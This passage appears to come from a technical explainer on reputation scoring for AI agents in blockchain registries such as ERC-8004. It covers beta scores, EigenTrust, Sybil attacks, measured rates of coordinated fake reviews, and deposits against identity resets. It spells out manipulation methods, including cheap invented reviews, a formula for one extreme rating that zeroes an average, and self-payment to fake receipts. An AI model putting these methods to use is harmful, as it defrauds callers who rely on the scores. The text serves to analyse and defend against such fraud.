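The result is the expected success rate for a caller that starts by considering every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. A provider with no record scores 0.5. A provider with eight good outcomes out of ten scores 9/12, or 0.75. This is slightly below its raw success rate of 0.8 because luck could have affected the ten outcomes.

The score doesn't show how much evidence it is based on, since one success in two tasks and 100 in 200 both give 0.5. A caller should also look at the number of outcomes.

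The formula also treats every report as genuine. If the provider with eight good outcomes in ten adds twenty invented good reports, its score rises to 29/32, or 0.91. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found that posting a report cost a median of $0.0027 on Base, one of the cheaper networks, and $0.055 on Ethereum. At those prices, the twenty invented reports would cost about five cents on Base and $1.10 on Ethereum.

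The registry's built-in summary, a plain average, is even easier to manipulate because it accepts enormous numbers. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single new rating can move the average to any target τ:

new rating = (*n* + 1)τ − *nm*

The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Using the median, or counting each rating only as good or bad, prevents this attack but doesn't protect against large numbers of ordinary-looking fake ratings.

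### Deciding which reporters to believe

Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) developed TRAVOS, a trust model in which a caller relies first on its own experience of a provider and asks other agents for reports only if that experience is insufficient. The caller then compares each reporter's earlier reports with its own results from the same providers. The less accurate those reports were, the less the reporter's new opinion can change the caller's estimate.

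A simplified version multiplies each report by a weight. If the twenty invented reports came from sources with a weight of 0.1, they would count as two, and the provider's score would be (8 + 2 + 1) / (10 + 2 + 2), or 0.79 instead of 0.91. But the caller can learn a reporter's weight only if both have used some of the same providers. It must also choose a weight for unknown reporters. A high weight lets attackers gain influence by creating new identities, but a low one also discounts reports from honest newcomers. An attacker could also gain a high weight by reporting accurately for months, then lie about one valuable provider.

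EigenTrust, which Kamvar and colleagues designed for file-sharing networks, starts instead from a few parties chosen in advance as trustworthy. Trust flows from them to the agents they have had good dealings with, then to the agents those agents trust, and so on. The calculation repeats the following step until the values settle:

*t*<sub>*j*</sub> = (1 − *a*) Σ *t*<sub>*i*</sub>*c*<sub>*ij*</sub> + *ap*<sub>*j*</sub>

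Here *t*<sub>*j*</sub> is agent *j*'s share of all trust, *c*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the fraction of agent *i*'s trust that goes to *j*, and *p*<sub>*j*</sub> is *j*'s share of the starting trust, which is zero for every agent outside the chosen group. The constant *a* sets how much trust returns to that group at each step.

Creating many identities to gain influence is called a Sybil attack. If a group of fake identities praise only one another and no honest agent trusts any of them, they end up with no trust. If honest agents mistakenly give them 1% of their trust and *a* is 0.2, the group ends up with about 3.8% of all trust, whether it has 20 members or 20,000. *AgentValve* (2026) uses the same principle to limit payments according to the credit that honest agents extend to a group. However, whoever picks the starting parties has great influence, and a good provider with no connection to those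 parties gets no trust.

A caller could also start from the providers it has used before. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) rates providers by following payments outwards from those a buyer already trusts. It uses records of 66 million agent payments, worth $6.1 million. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers had spent in total, and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that relies on buyers with similar purchases. Real attackers may find strategies that the simulation did not include.

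Following the payments matters because proof of payment alone is weak evidence. A provider can pay itself from a second wallet and attach the genuine receipt to a fake review.

### What the live registries contain

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and feedback entry on three networks up to 13 May 2026. To find coordinated reviewers, they traced where each reviewer's wallet first got its funds and flagged groups with a common source. The shares of agents with feedback are calculated from the study's counts.

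| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with any feedback | 4.8% | 4.8% | 56.1% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

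About one agent in five had any feedback. Base had 28,592 rated agents but fewer than 8,000 whose files listed a service. So most of the rated agents there had no valid listing of anything a caller could use, at least by the end of the study, even though Base looks much more active than the other chains.

A common source of funds does not prove fraud, because unrelated people may get their first cryptocurrency from the same exchange. But some of the behaviour is hard to explain innocently. On Base, one party funded 80 wallets that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of those wallets never made another transaction. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged feedback raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

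There was also little sign that reviewers had used the agents. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each network had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made the kind of payment agents there normally use, although some may have tried free services or paid in other ways. For 159 agents with reviews on both Base and BNB Smart Chain, the two scores had a correlation of 0.05. Reviewers may have rated different qualities on each network, but then a caller can't treat the scores as a general measure of reliability.

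*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents, which all registered within eight hours. About ten weeks later, 628 of them had feedback. A single address had written 65.8% of it, mostly automated checks on whether an agent was online. Such checks may be honest, but they don't show whether an agent can summarise a contract well. Liu also found one review by an agent's owner, which the rules forbid, though the reviewer may have acquired the agent after writing the review.

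Neither study measured reciprocal reviews, in which two agents rate each other favourably, so how common these are is unknown.

The registries have continued to grow. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records across 26 networks on 3 August. Their source, a public registry service, listed fewer agents on Base than Xiong and colleagues had found in May, so the two counts don't give a reliable growth rate.

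### Newcomers and identity resets

Even an honest reputation system can favour incumbents, because callers prefer providers with a record and a newcomer can't build one without work. Under the beta formula, a newcomer needs only 15 successes in a row to reach 0.94, the same score as an incumbent with 95 successes in 100 tasks. The difficulty is getting those first 15 tasks. Callers can set aside some low-stakes work for newcomers, or test them on old contracts. An operator confident in its agent could also pay for validation.

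However, anything that helps newcomers also helps a bad provider that returns under a new name. If Clause Digest had three good outcomes in ten, it would score 0.33, and registering again would raise its score to 0.5. Callers could start every newcomer below 0.5, but that would also put honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

A deposit makes it more expensive to cheat and start again. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, calculate how large it must be. Suppose an agent handles business worth *v*, of which it can steal a share θ or honestly earn a share *f*. A new identity costs *k*, and the agent loses its deposit, a share *s* of *v*, if it cheats. Tying up the deposit costs an honest agent a fraction *b* of its value. Leaving aside future income and the cost of doing the work, cheating pays better when

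*s* < (θ − *f* − *k*/*v*) / (1 − *b*)

For an agent that handles $1,000, could steal half of it, earns a 5% fee, pays $50 for a new identity and loses 2% on its deposit, the deposit threshold is about $408, or 41% of the money it handles. A smaller deposit may be enough if the agent expects a lot of future work. But Gatta and colleagues point out that a good reputation also brings an agent more money it could steal, so a trusted agent may have more incentive to cheat than an unknown one.

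*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes tying every agent to one verified person. A restarted agent would then keep its past, and a hundred endorsements from one person's agents would count as one. But someone would have to verify those people, and operators would lose the freedom ERC-8004 gives them to register without permission. The owner of an identity can also sell it along with its good record. The blockchain records the sale, so a caller can discount earlier reviews.

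### Unclear blame and outdated outcomes

A bad result doesn't always show who caused it. If Clause Digest passes the cross-references to another agent and the summary is wrong, the planner sees only Clause Digest's mistake. The planner can reasonably rate Clause Digest for the whole job, since Clause Digest chose its supplier, and Clause Digest can then rate the supplier. ERC-8004 lets a reviewer link feedback to a particular task and lets anyone attach a response, so a provider can reply that the planner asked about the wrong party. But people may not notice the error until the parties go to court two years later. If the planner has recorded a success by then, it would have to revoke that review and post a new one. A lawyer checking a random sample of summaries would catch some of these errors sooner.

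Old outcomes also become poor evidence when an operator changes the model, and ERC-8004 does little to reveal such a change. A contributor to the *ERC-8004* thread objected that the language model is not part of an agent's recorded identity. Callers can give old outcomes less weight, but they can keep a separate record for each version only if they learn when the model changed, either from an honest operator or through the outside checks described earlier.

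### Claims on a blockchain

Writing a claim to a blockchain doesn't make it true. According to the specification, ERC-8004 cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes the same limit for oracles, services that bring outside data to a blockchain. An oracle can prove that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate.

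The best argument for using a blockchain, which *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) also gives, is that it makes particular claims auditable. Anyone can see which address posted a review and when, and whether a payment took place. Xiong and colleagues could trace the 80 wallets on Base because the records were public and nobody could erase them. A private marketplace could detect the same pattern in its own data, but its customers would have to trust it to look and to report what it found.

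The permanent record is also limited, because the blockchain usually holds only a link to a longer file and sometimes the file's fingerprint. The fingerprint can reveal a change to the file but can't restore a missing one. Liu could retrieve a valid registration file for only 72 of the 2,144 early agents that had a link to one. A caller should therefore keep its own copy of anything it may need in a dispute, as it should with a signed Agent Card.
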